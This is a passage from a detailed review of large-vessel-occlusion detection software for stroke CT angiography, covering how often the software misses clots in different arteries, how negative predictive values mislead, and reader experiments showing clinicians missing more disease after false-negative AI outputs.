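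Sensitivity has to be defined more broadly here than in an accuracy study, because it must also count a clot as missed if the scan never reached the server. If that happened to one scan in ten, sensitivity would fall from 87.8% to 79%, and the net gain from 3.7 patients to 1.3. The formula leaves out the harm from false alerts, and it assumes that the clots the software misses are no harder for doctors to find than the others. If they are harder, doctors would have missed more of them even without the software, so false reassurance would cause fewer additional misses.

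Even in the favourable column, the software helps some patients and harms others, which a hospital's average would not show. About six people per 1,000 get a timely diagnosis that they would otherwise have missed, while between two and three miss one that they would have had in a hospital without the software. Those harmed are likely to have clots of kinds that the software has difficulty detecting, or in arteries that it doesn't cover. Viz LVO's sensitivity to a blocked basilar artery is in effect zero by design, so a patient with this condition can be harmed by false reassurance but can't benefit from the software.

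### How much reliance is warranted

Doctors who relax when no alert comes may be doing the right thing. An alert system is of little use if they still check every scan exactly as before, and time spent on a scan that is almost certainly clear is taken from other patients. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* makes this case for software that looks for bleeding in the brain. The meta-analysis argues that, in a typical emergency department, fewer than 2% of the scans the software calls negative contain a bleed, which supports "confident deprioritization" of those scans.

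People can also rely on automation too little. The students who kept watching the gauge when their alarm never missed a failure gained nothing from it and steered worse. We therefore can't tell whether a drop in vigilance is complacency without knowing how much vigilance the situation called for. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a standard for a simulated flight by calculating how often an ideal operator would check each instrument and the penalty for departing from that rate.

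As a rough standard, looking carefully at a patient's arteries straight away is worthwhile if the chance that she has an LVO despite the absence of an alert, multiplied by the benefit of finding it promptly, outweighs the drawbacks of looking, including the time taken from other patients. At the sensitivity and specificity that Karamchandani and colleagues measured, a patient who began with a 1% chance of an LVO has a chance of about one in 440 when no alert comes, so her scan can reasonably wait its turn. A patient who began at 30% still has a chance of about one in eleven, and that risk of lasting disability justifies a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

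The meta-analysis of bleed-detection software supports "deprioritization" as long as that means reading a low-risk patient's scan later. The paper also describes its results as strong evidence for using the software to rule out a bleed, which is a much stronger claim. A doctor relies too much on LVO software when they give a missing alert more weight than the software's accuracy in similar patients justifies, for example by abandoning the diagnosis of LVO in someone who cannot speak.

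Few clinicians could know that accuracy for the patient in front of them, and knowing it might not be enough. In Skitka's first experiment, the students estimated on average that their aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Although they underestimated the aid, they still missed 41% of the events it failed to announce.

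## How often the software misses an occlusion

In most published tests, LVO software misses 5% to 25% of blockages in the internal carotid and M1, the arteries it is mainly built to check. It misses about 40% when researchers also count clots in M2, the basilar and other nearby arteries. A doctor who gets no alert needs both figures, because nobody yet knows which artery is blocked, if any.

### Which arteries count

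In *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage*, Kunst, Gupta and colleagues (2024) examined two authorised products at two American hospitals. The FDA funded the study, and some FDA researchers took part. The software flagged 85.3% of carotid and M1 occlusions at one hospital and 90.7% at the other. When the researchers counted all the proximal vessels, sensitivity fell to 59.9% and 59.4%. The American College of Radiology (2023), some of whose members worked on the study, said the results for the larger arteries were similar to the manufacturers' results. Performance was worse in M2 and the other first- and second-order branches inside the skull.

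Viz LVO showed the same pattern in a three-tiered hospital network that ran it on 1,822 consecutive stroke-team CTAs in 2019 and 2020. Measured against radiologists' readings, it found 93.8% of occlusions at the end of the internal carotid or in M1, but only 74.6% when M2 occlusions were included. It found 58% of occlusions near the start of M2 and 28% of those further along. The 74.6% figure excludes 48 of the network's 190 occlusions, which were in other arteries. If the software flagged none of those 48, it found about 56% of all 190, close to what Kunst and colleagues measured.

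In *Performance of An Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues (2024) compared Viz.ai's output with radiologists' reports on a larger set of scans, from 3,576 patients at one large stroke centre. Sensitivity was 91% for the carotid and M1. It fell to 74% when they added M2 and to 65% when they added all the medium-sized arteries. When they instead added the basilar and the vertebral arteries that feed it, sensitivity was 73%.

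Some of these misses were in arteries outside the product's intended use, so it would be unfair to call them malfunctions. Doctors would have left some of the M2 clots in place even if the software had flagged them. But a blocked basilar artery can be as urgent as a blocked M1.

### The clots that software tends to miss

A detection rate averaged over several arteries can hide the fact that the software misses every occlusion in one of them. Mellander, Hillal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software*, ran the detector from Canon's stroke package on 400 Swedish CTAs. Half came from consecutive patients scanned for any reason, and half from patients who had gone on to thrombectomy. They compared the software's results with the original reports, and a senior neuroradiologist settled any disagreements.

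The software found 87% of M1 occlusions and 84% of those at the top of the internal carotid, where it divides. It found only 4 of 30 clots in the first half of M2 and none of 31 in the second half. It also missed all 20 clots in the carotid just below the division and all 17 at the back of the brain. Of these locations, only the back of the brain was outside the software's intended use. Most of the patients with M2 clots had received thrombectomy, so their doctors evidently thought the clots worth removing.

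Two years earlier, *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* reported that the same product found 153 of 156 LVOs, after the researchers had excluded 28 of 406 cases, mostly for technical faults such as weak contrast or movement. Mellander and colleagues could not explain why the software found only 54% of occlusions in the front of the brain in their own study. They doubted that image quality was to blame, and suggested that the developers might have trained the software on too few clots below the point where the carotid divides.

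A South Korean comparison helps explain why the software misses some clots. *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested two products on 176 consecutive patients with suspected stroke. One of the researchers works for JLK, which makes JLK LVO. Two neuroradiologists, who did not see the software's results, agreed on whether each scan showed a large-vessel occlusion. RAPID CTA uses a fixed rule that compares how much contrast-filled artery appears on the two sides of the brain. JLK LVO is a deep-learning program that its developers trained on scans from 2,045 patients.

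Although the products use different methods, each missed 9 of the 53 occlusions, and six of the nine were the same. If their misses were unrelated, we would expect them to share one or two. All six shared misses were in M2. Most were short or far along the branch, in patients with good collaterals, the connecting arteries that can carry blood around a blockage. Contrast also flows through the collaterals and fills the artery beyond the clot, so the scan looks nearly normal. Ha and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is the CTA itself rather than the choice of algorithm. If so, buying a second detector to check the first would give a hospital little added protection against these clots.

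With a lower alert threshold, the software misses fewer occlusions but raises more false alerts. When Ha and colleagues set both products to catch 91% of occlusions, specificity fell to about 80%. When they set the products to catch only 75%, there were almost no false alerts.

### Scans with no result

These sensitivities mostly describe scans that the software could analyse. Kunst and colleagues reported that the software gave no result for 79 of 704 scans (11%) at one hospital and 20 of 642 (3%) at the other. In *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion*, Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius (2026) tested Aidoc's software on 3,031 CTAs from a Swedish region with ten hospitals, and 227 (7.5%) had no valid output. At Sriwastwa and colleagues' centre, only 14 of 3,590 scans (0.4%) were technically unfit for analysis. The failure rate seems to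 depend heavily on the hospital and its scanning routine, so each hospital has to measure its own.

*How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke by Modern Technologies* reports that Viz LVO did not process 41 of the 650 CTAs in one series, because of metal, movement, too little contrast or uneven spacing between the image slices.

Leaving out scans that the software fails to process can make a product look much better than it is in use. Chan, Sibtain and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning algorithm in acute stroke*, tested RAPID CTA on consecutive patients at King's College Hospital in London. Two neuroradiologists read the scans without seeing the software's output. The software found 12 of the 13 LVOs it analysed, a sensitivity of 92.3%, and Chan and colleagues called it "robust and reliable". But it produced no output for three other LVOs, so it flagged 12 of 16 overall,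 or 75%.

The false omission rate changes even more. Of the 65 scans that the software analysed and classified as negative, one had an LVO (1.5%). Of all 79 patients for whom it flagged nothing, whether or not it had analysed the scan, four had an LVO (5.1%). Clinicians at King's could check the hospital's image archive to see whether the software had produced an output. A doctor who gets only phone alerts cannot tell a negative result from a scan that was not analysed, so the relevant figure for that doctor is 5.1%.

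### The same product in different hospitals

Running two products on the same patients ought to show which misses more, but the answer varies from hospital to hospital. Delora, Hadjialiakbari and colleagues, in *Viz LVO versus Rapid LVO in detection of large vessel occlusion*, ran both on 360 patients in 2022, with a radiologist's interpretation as the reference. Each found 87% of the 47 LVOs. Viz had a specificity of 96% and Rapid 85%, so Rapid raised many more false alerts. Both made more errors in patients with hardened arteries in the brain or a weakly pumping heart. (A weak heart delivers contrast to the brain slowly, which may be the reason.)

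A much larger comparison in San Jose, California, gave a very different result. RapidAI's *DUEL Study published in AJNR* reports that the two products ran side by side on 1,523 stroke alerts, 147 of which involved an LVO. Rapid found 144 of them and Viz found 108. This account comes from the company that makes Rapid. The study also counted severe narrowing of an artery as an LVO, which Karamchandani and colleagues did not, so some of Viz's 39 misses may have been narrowed arteries rather than blocked ones.

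Commercial interests could also favour Viz.ai. HCA Healthcare, which supported Delora and colleagues' study, owns a minority stake in the company, and one of the researchers is a consultant to it. The San Jose hospital also belongs to HCA, so the stake did not guarantee a favourable result. The review *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* describes a comparison of Aidoc and RapidAI in 50 patients that found no significant difference between them, with true positive rates of 78% and 74%.

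*Catch More or Call Fewer?*, a conference abstract by Javed, Almasri and colleagues, reports pooled sensitivities of 85% for Rapid and 75% for Viz across 18 studies and 14,387 patients, though only five of the studies tested Viz. It would be rash to choose a product on these figures without testing it locally, and even more rash to tell the emergency department that its software catches 98% of clots because it did so in San Jose.

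### What a negative does to the odds

The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, measures how far a negative result should lower a doctor's suspicion of an LVO. The odds of an LVO after a negative result are the odds before the scan multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0 would rule out an LVO.

Susanti, Cuandra and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion*, pooled 11 studies with 10,937 patients. They estimated sensitivity at 87%, specificity at 95% and the negative likelihood ratio at 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.25. ContaCT's premarket figures, 87.8% and 89.6%, give almost the same ratio:

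(1 − 0.878) ÷ 0.896 = 0.136.

Suppose that 10% of scanned patients have an LVO. The odds that a patient has one are then 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying those odds by the negative likelihood ratio of 0.136 gives 0.015, so the chance of an LVO after a negative result is about 1.5%. If a patient's symptoms alone give her a 50% chance, her odds are 1 to 1, and a negative result lowers them to 0.136, a chance of about 12%. Across the meta-analysis's confidence interval, her chance could be anywhere from 3% to 20%.

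Susanti and colleagues conclude that scans with a negative software result need careful re-examination. This is good advice, but their reasoning is poor. They call the likelihood ratio "not significant" and infer that the software is weak at excluding an LVO. However, the whole confidence interval lies far below 1, so a negative result clearly makes an LVO less likely, though not by enough to rule one out in a high-risk patient.

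Their pooled estimate should also be read with some caution because it mixes studies that counted only carotid and M1 clots with others that included M2. Their table of studies also lists Chan and colleagues' positive and negative predictive values as if they were sensitivity and specificity, and gives the early CINA validation a sensitivity of 76% instead of 98.1%. If these errors carried over into the calculation, the correct average could be somewhat different.

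The ratio also varies by artery. For a clot that the software never detects, it is 1 (or slightly more, since false alerts remove some patients without an occlusion from the group without an alert). In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with severe symptoms, 300 have a carotid or M1 occlusion, 150 have an M2 occlusion, 50 have a clot in a location the software doesn't analyze, and 500 have no occlusion. In this example, the software flags 90% of the carotid and M1 clots and half of the M2 clots, with a specificity of 93%.

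The software then raises no alert for 620 of them: 30 with a carotid or M1 occlusion, 75 with an M2 occlusion, 50 with a clot elsewhere and 465 with none. A quarter of the patients without an alert therefore still have a blocked artery. Their chance of a carotid or M1 clot has dropped from 30% to 5%, but their chance of an M2 clot has dropped only from 15% to 12%, and their chance of a clot elsewhere has risen from 5% to 8%. The starting numbers are invented, but the direction of the changes is real. A doctor who reads the CTA when there is no alert should pay particular attention to M2 and the arteries at the back of the brain.

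### Why 99% is less impressive than it sounds

Accuracy papers often report the negative predictive value, which is 100% minus the false omission rate. For LVO software it is often 98% or 99%, mainly because few of the scanned patients have an occlusion.

The negative predictive value falls quickly as occlusions become more common. Andralojc, Kim and Edwards (2023), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a decision-support software*, tested Brainomix's e-CTA on 300 scans from a district hospital in Cornwall, 7% of which showed an LVO. *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke* reports a test of the same product in 545 patients, using as the reference the readings of experts who did not see its output. That study counted any arterial abnormality, not just LVOs, and more than half of the patients had one. The table compares these results with others, and its last column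 shows the negative predictive value of a program that never raises an alert.

| Study and product | Scans with the target condition | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value | The same if no alert ever came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karamchandani and colleagues, Viz | 5.7% | 78% | 99% | 94% |
| Andralojc and colleagues, e-CTA | 7% | 86% | 99% | 93% |
| Delora and colleagues, Viz | 13% | 87% | 98% | 87% |
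| Ha and colleagues, RAPID | 30% | 83% | 93% | 70% |
| Mellander and colleagues, CINA | 50% | 54% | 67% | 50% |
| *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke*, e-CTA | 53% | 72% | 69% | 47% |

Ha and colleagues' software was more sensitive than Karamchandani and colleagues', but its negative predictive value was six percentage points lower because five times as many of Ha and colleagues' patients had an occlusion. Researchers can raise the negative predictive value by including patients who were unlikely to have a stroke. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Powered Identification of Large-Vessel Occlusions* tested Viz LVO on 1,167 consecutive head-and-neck CTAs, of which only 404 followed a stroke protocol. Of the patients, 75 (6.4%) had an LVO, and the software detected 61 of them.

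Negative predictive value is also a bad way to tell good detectors from poor ones. In San Jose, Viz missed 13 times as many LVOs as Rapid did, but their negative predictive values, calculated from the published percentages, differ by only 2.8 points (about 97.0% for Viz and 99.8% for Rapid). Javed and colleagues' pooled values, 97% for Viz and 98% for Rapid, differ by only one point despite a ten-point difference in sensitivity.

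Some papers nevertheless treat a high negative predictive value as protection against missed clots. The researchers in the 1,822-scan network reported a value of 99.7% for the end of the carotid and M1. They concluded that fast diagnosis with a high negative predictive value makes doctors less likely to miss patients who could still benefit from treatment. Two of them had research funding from Viz.ai. *Artificial intelligence in ischemic stroke images*, a review, also says that the software's high negative predictive value can reduce missed diagnoses.

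Neither paper explicitly tells doctors to exclude an LVO when there is no alert, but readers could easily infer it. The reasoning is also backwards, because software prevents a missed diagnosis by sending an alert that makes someone look. A high negative predictive value means only that most patients without an alert had no LVO. Andralojc and colleagues, who also found a high value (99%), were more careful. They warned that predictive values are unlikely to hold in a hospital where occlusions are more or less common than in the test.

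### Radiologists miss clots too

Radiologists also miss occlusions, so a fair test compares the software with their performance in practice. In the Swedish study, Andersson and colleagues compared Aidoc's software with the radiology reports written in routine care. Among 218 occlusions in arteries the software covers, the software found 178 (81.7%) and the radiologists reported 177 (81.2%). The software found slightly more of the large-vessel occlusions and the radiologists slightly more of the medium-vessel ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The software found occlusions in 42 examinations where the radiologists had missed them, and it raised 11 false alerts.

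Other estimates of human error are in the same range. *Diagnosis of Ischemic Stroke* cites a study by Fasen and colleagues in which the first reading of the CTA missed as many as 20% of LVOs. Doctors who were not radiologists missed more, and M2 clots were missed more often than those closer to the heart. *Utility of automated CT perfusion software in acute ischemic stroke* cites a false negative rate of about 30% for CTA alone, and adds that errors may increase at night, when fewer neuroradiologists are available. In Cornwall, the software missed three of 21 LVOs and found four that the radiologists had missed.

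So a second look by software could catch many clots that radiologists overlook. In the Swedish figures, the two make up for each other's mistakes almost perfectly, but the study's design exaggerates this. The researchers re-read only the scans that the software or the radiologist's report had marked as positive or doubtful, so a clot that both had passed over without any doubt was not counted.

The software and the radiologists may both have missed about 12 occlusions beyond the 218 counted. This rough estimate assumes that at least one of them found each of the 218 and that they miss occlusions independently. Since one found 178 and the other 177, both would have found 137, and the true total would be about 178 × 177 ÷ 137, or 230. If they tend to miss the same occlusions, the total would be higher.

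Radiologists can also miss clots just below the point where the internal carotid artery divides, the site where CINA missed all 20. In *Endovascular thrombectomy for subterminal internal carotid artery occlusions*, Hall, Hansen and colleagues (2026) checked the first radiology reports of 42 patients with such clots from one Swedish region, and 16 reports (38%) did not mention the occlusion. Contrast slows and fades below this kind of clot, so the problem can seem to lie in the neck. Blood crossing from the other side of the brain may also keep the middle cerebral artery full. All 42 patients eventually had a thrombectomy, so the data exclude patients whose clots were never found, and the real share of missed occlusions is probably higher.

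These patients also waited longer. In the national registry, the median time from first symptoms to the start of thrombectomy was 4 hours 21 minutes for clots below the division and 3 hours 31 minutes for those at it. The study did not examine software, but when a radiologist misses a clot below the division, the lack of an alert could seem to confirm that there is no clot.

Accuracy studies do not record what clinicians did with the software's output, so they cannot show whether clinicians rule out an occlusion too early when there is no alert. Ha and colleagues say they did not assess the effect on physicians' decisions. The American College of Radiology warned that clinicians who get results on their phones may mistake triage for diagnosis, especially when no expert radiologist is available, but we cannot infer how often that happens from the sensitivities in Kunst and colleagues' study.

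Some of these studies could overlook clots that radiologists missed because the software raised no alert. Karamchandani, Sriwastwa and their colleagues took the radiologist's report as the correct answer. If a radiologist knows that no alert has come, searches less carefully and misses a clot, the report and the software agree that the artery is open, and the study counts the scan as a true negative. Andralojc and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own study. They re-examined only the scans on which the software and the report disagreed, and the software's findings were in the image archive alongside the scans the radiologists were reading.

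## Reader experiments with wrong negative outputs

Two reader studies of LVO software found that it helped clinicians on average, but neither gave separate results for the occlusions the software missed. No one seems to have published an experiment that deliberately showed clinicians a false negative on a stroke scan. Researchers have done this with breast and chest images, and readers missed many more cancers than they did without software.

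### Two experiments with stroke scans

Nagaratnam, Mathieson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, asked 21 NHS clinicians, most of them stroke specialists, to read 20 CTAs, ten of which showed a blocked internal carotid or middle cerebral artery. Each clinician read a random half of the scans with Brainomix's e-CTA and the rest without it. A second session at least two weeks later swapped the halves, but nine of the 21 clinicians did only the first. The software displayed a heatmap of reduced blood flow in the vessels, a score for the collaterals and the location of any occlusion it had found, which is much more information than an alert alone provides.

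With the software, sensitivity rose from 82% to 94% and specificity from 75% to 91%. Three of the researchers worked for Brainomix.

The study did not test what happens when the software is wrong. The paper does not report the software's results for the 20 scans, so it is unclear whether any clinician saw a false negative. Probably few did. With the software, clinicians answered a plain "no" in only 3 of 161 readings of scans with an occlusion. If the software had missed even one of the ten occlusions, about 16 of those readings would have come with a false negative, and the clinicians would have accepted at most three of them outright. So either the software missed none of the occlusions or the clinicians were remarkably good at overruling it.

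Clinicians could also answer that they needed a second opinion, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. Clinicians gave this answer 42 times without the software and 18 times with it. Most of the drop was in patients with no occlusion, where requests fell from 28 to 9. Asking less often is sensible when the program is usually right, but when it misses a clot, its negative result could reassure a doubtful doctor who would otherwise have asked a colleague.

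Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024) came closer to an answer in *Automated detection of large vessel occlusion using deep learning*, because their software certainly made mistakes. Four South Korean residents, from radiology, neurology, neurosurgery and emergency medicine, read CTAs from 595 stroke patients twice, once with the JLK LVO software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. An occlusion of the internal carotid, M1 or M2 was present in 275 patients, and the software missed 39 of them. The residents' average sensitivity rose from 87.8% without the software to 91.8% with it. Most of the gain came from one resident, who improved from 80% to 92%, while another did not improve. Five of the nine researchers worked for JLK.

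The paper does not report how the residents did on the 39 occlusions that the software missed, but its totals give a minimum for how many they found. Four residents reading 39 scans makes 156 readings with a false negative. With the software, the residents missed about 90 occlusions in all. Even if the software had also missed all of these, the residents still found at least about 66 of the 156, or 42%, so they did not simply copy the software.

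We can't tell whether the readers would have found more of the 39 without the software. Overall, they missed about 44 fewer occlusions with it than without it. The difference would be the same if they found 44 more of the clots it flagged and missed no more of the others, or if they found 64 more flagged clots and missed 20 more unflagged ones.

The residents also saw the program's probability for each scan, which a doctor waiting for an alert does not see. The researchers counted anything below 0.5 as negative. Lowering the cutoff to 0.36 would have caught about six more occlusions, so the residents saw scores between 0.36 and 0.5 for those patients, and scores that close to the cutoff might well make someone look again.

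Studies of related software report similar average gains. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (2026), emergency clinicians with AI were about as sensitive as radiologists to critical abnormalities on plain head CTs, although specificity fell. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, AI raised readers' sensitivity to difficult strokes on MRI from 75% to 91%. The software itself had a sensitivity of 94%, so the readers' average mostly reflects scans on which it was right.

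### Cancers that the software missed

The strongest evidence about false negatives comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with software from Lunit, which scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10.

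The researchers chose mammograms on which the software was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised a false alarm on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer. Of the 14 missed cancers, a typical reader found ten without AI (median sensitivity 71%) and five or six with it (39%).

The changes in eye movements were much smaller. On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI, against 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a median reading time of 25 seconds for a mammogram with no prompts, so the difference is less than one fixation per reading. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers, who interpret this as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. That may be part of the explanation, but one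 fixation seems too little to account for the loss of almost half of the detections. Perhaps the readers often looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, which would hardly change their eye movements.

The readers' fixations were also slightly shorter with AI (0.54 versus 0.56 seconds). The researchers' abstract reports this result for the false alarms, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers.

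The results for false alarms are harder to explain. Specificity on those 14 mammograms rose from 21% to 39%, whereas simply deferring to the software would have led readers to recall more healthy women when it marked something. The scores may be part of the reason. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram with three prompts, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader who sees a score of 10 on a doubtful patch may be reassured. The researchers count that prompt as a false alarm, but it could affect the reader more like a negative result.

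The readers may simply have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, whatever the software displayed. They would then miss more cancers and dismiss more false alarms, which is what happened. The experiment can't rule this out because the round without AI always came first. Having half of the readers start with AI would have helped. But Hall reports that fixations changed only when the software was wrong, and a general change between rounds should have affected the other mammograms too. Memory of the first round would also have tended to help readers find the cancers again.

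The results come from ten readers, one product and 14 missed cancers. Hall adds that the readers had little experience using AI. With more practice, they might have learned where the software tends to fail, or they might have come to trust it more.

### Earlier tests of false reassurance

Alberdi and colleagues found a similar result in 2004 with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. When the software had missed a cancer, readers who used it recognised the cancer 21% of the time, against 46% for readers without it, according to the summary in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). This result and that of Taib and colleagues are more convincing together than either is alone, because each study avoids a weakness of the other. Taib and colleagues had the same people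 read with and without AI, so the order of the sessions might explain the difference they found. Alberdi and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing two separate groups, though those groups may have differed in skill.

Bernstein and colleagues then ran their own experiment with chest X-rays. Radiologists read the same 90 images on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists believed they were testing real products, but the researchers had made up the results. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared on each image, and an experimenter read it aloud. The researchers labeled four of the cancers "Normal" and eight clear images "Abnormal".

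The radiologists missed an estimated 2.7% of those four cancers without AI, but between 21% and 33% with the false "Normal" label, depending on how the researchers presented the AI results. The researchers analysed only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had guessed that the experiment was about the readers' behaviour, so each percentage is based on just 20 readings. But the radiologists almost always recognised these cancers without help, so difficult images are unlikely to explain the misses.

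Unlike the mammogram readers, these radiologists also followed the false alarms. Their false positive rate on the eight clear images rose from 51% to between 81% and 86%. They received a verdict on each image rather than a numerical score, which may explain the difference between the two groups.

The same thing can happen with commercial software. The validation study *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* describes a physician who had correctly identified a cancer on a chest X-ray but changed the answer after the software missed it.

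The table shows the three experiments that compared readers with and without software on cancers that the software missed. The last column gives the share of detections lost.

| Experiment | Cancers found without software | Cancers found with it | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | 46% | 21% | 54% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | 97% | 67% to 79% | 19% to 31% |

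Some better-known experiments provide less evidence about missed disease. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% to 46% of the time when it was wrong, depending on their experience.

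The drop is large, but the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not readings with and without AI. Part of the difference therefore comes from the right suggestions helping readers. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the percentages to practice because the AI was simulated and its errors were frequent.

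AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own assessment, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they made their own assessment first, they changed a correct answer to match the altered advice in 34%. Adding heatmaps that showed which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. The article doesn't report results separately for false reassurance and false alarms.

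The experiment anatomically closest to stroke tested only false alarms, so it didn't measure the effect of a missed aneurysm. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 MR scans. On half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there, and these false marks made readers more likely to suspect an aneurysm. The researchers also reported that many readers assumed commercial software must be tuned to catch nearly everything, and worried little about what it might miss. That attitude would be dangerous with stroke software that misses a fifth of occlusions.

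### When readers overrule the software

Other experiments show readers using AI well. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. AI improved their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue, raising the area under the curve from 0.93 to 0.97 (1 is perfect). Sensitivity rose from 82% to 87%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and specificity did not get worse.

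With AI, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area with the lesion. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on average it was. However, readers now examine the unmarked part of the breast less, and any cancer that the software has not marked is there.

Pesapane's commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes the same contrast between two studies published a week apart, one of them by Taib and colleagues. In the other, AI raised the number of cancers that general radiologists found towards the level of breast specialists. The findings are compatible because that study measured the overall result, while Taib and colleagues measured what happened when the software was wrong.

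Radiologists can also catch many of the software's misses. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested AI on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disease that makes bones break easily. At least five of the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them, including 52 where they recognised a fracture that the AI had missed. This count leaves out any missed fractures on which most of the radiologists agreed with the AI, so it doesn't show how often they were misled. Still, they knew that these children were likely to have fractures, much as a stroke team knows that a patient with sudden paralysis is likely to have a blocked artery.

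*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) gives some idea of how often pathologists adopt an AI's errors when those errors are rare. In this trial, pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). By the trial's strict definition, pathologists reached a wrong diagnosis by adopting the AI's error in 12 of the 120. This 10% rate is much lower than the rates in the mammography experiments. But pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong without AI, so the rate is probably higher among cases they would have diagnosed correctly on their own. The 120 errors also include many kinds of wrong diagnosis, whereas Taib and colleagues looked at missed cancers.

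### Does experience protect readers?

Experienced readers resist wrong suggestions better, but most of the evidence for this comes from false alarms. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category for only 20% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, compared with 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and 46% for very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers were significantly more biased than the others when the suggested category was too high. In the aneurysm study, false alarms significantly affected the inexperienced readers but not the two more experienced groups.

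Experience seems to protect readers less when the software misses something than when it raises a false alarm. Taib and colleagues' readers had screened mammograms for a median of 14 years, yet their sensitivity to the cancers the software missed fell by 32 percentage points. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, remarked that experienced readers handled the false alarms well but did badly with the cancers the software missed. One possible reason, which nobody has tested directly, is that a false alarm gives an expert something to examine and reject, while a miss leaves the expert to find the problem alone.

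In Pesapane's study, the least experienced radiologists followed altered advice in 42% of cases and the most experienced in 30%. Each group had only two radiologists, so one unusually trusting member could have produced the difference.

The results for less specialised staff are mixed. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) studied radiographers and students reading bone X-rays in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. AI feedback generally made them more accurate, but it did not help when the AI was wrong or when students read images that showed disease. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), wrong AI output lowered clinicians' accuracy from 63% to 53%. It fell from 68% to 45% among advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, and from 64% to 58% among physicians, though the estimates for both groups are very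 imprecise.

Software may also make trainees more certain without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence and not the category, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. In Nagaratnam and colleagues' study, clinicians' median confidence about occlusions also rose, from 62 to 75 out of 100. Their accuracy improved too, so the extra confidence was largely justified, but it would not be justified on a scan that the software had got wrong.

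This matters in stroke because the first person to act on a missing alert may not be a radiologist. *AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion*, a review of software for detecting signs of an LVO on plain CT, suggests that automation bias may be a particular risk for non-experts reading scans before a specialist or out of hours. These doctors also have the most to gain when the software is right. The Korean resident who improved from 80% to 92% had by far the lowest sensitivity of the four readers without AI.

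### From mammograms to a stroke team

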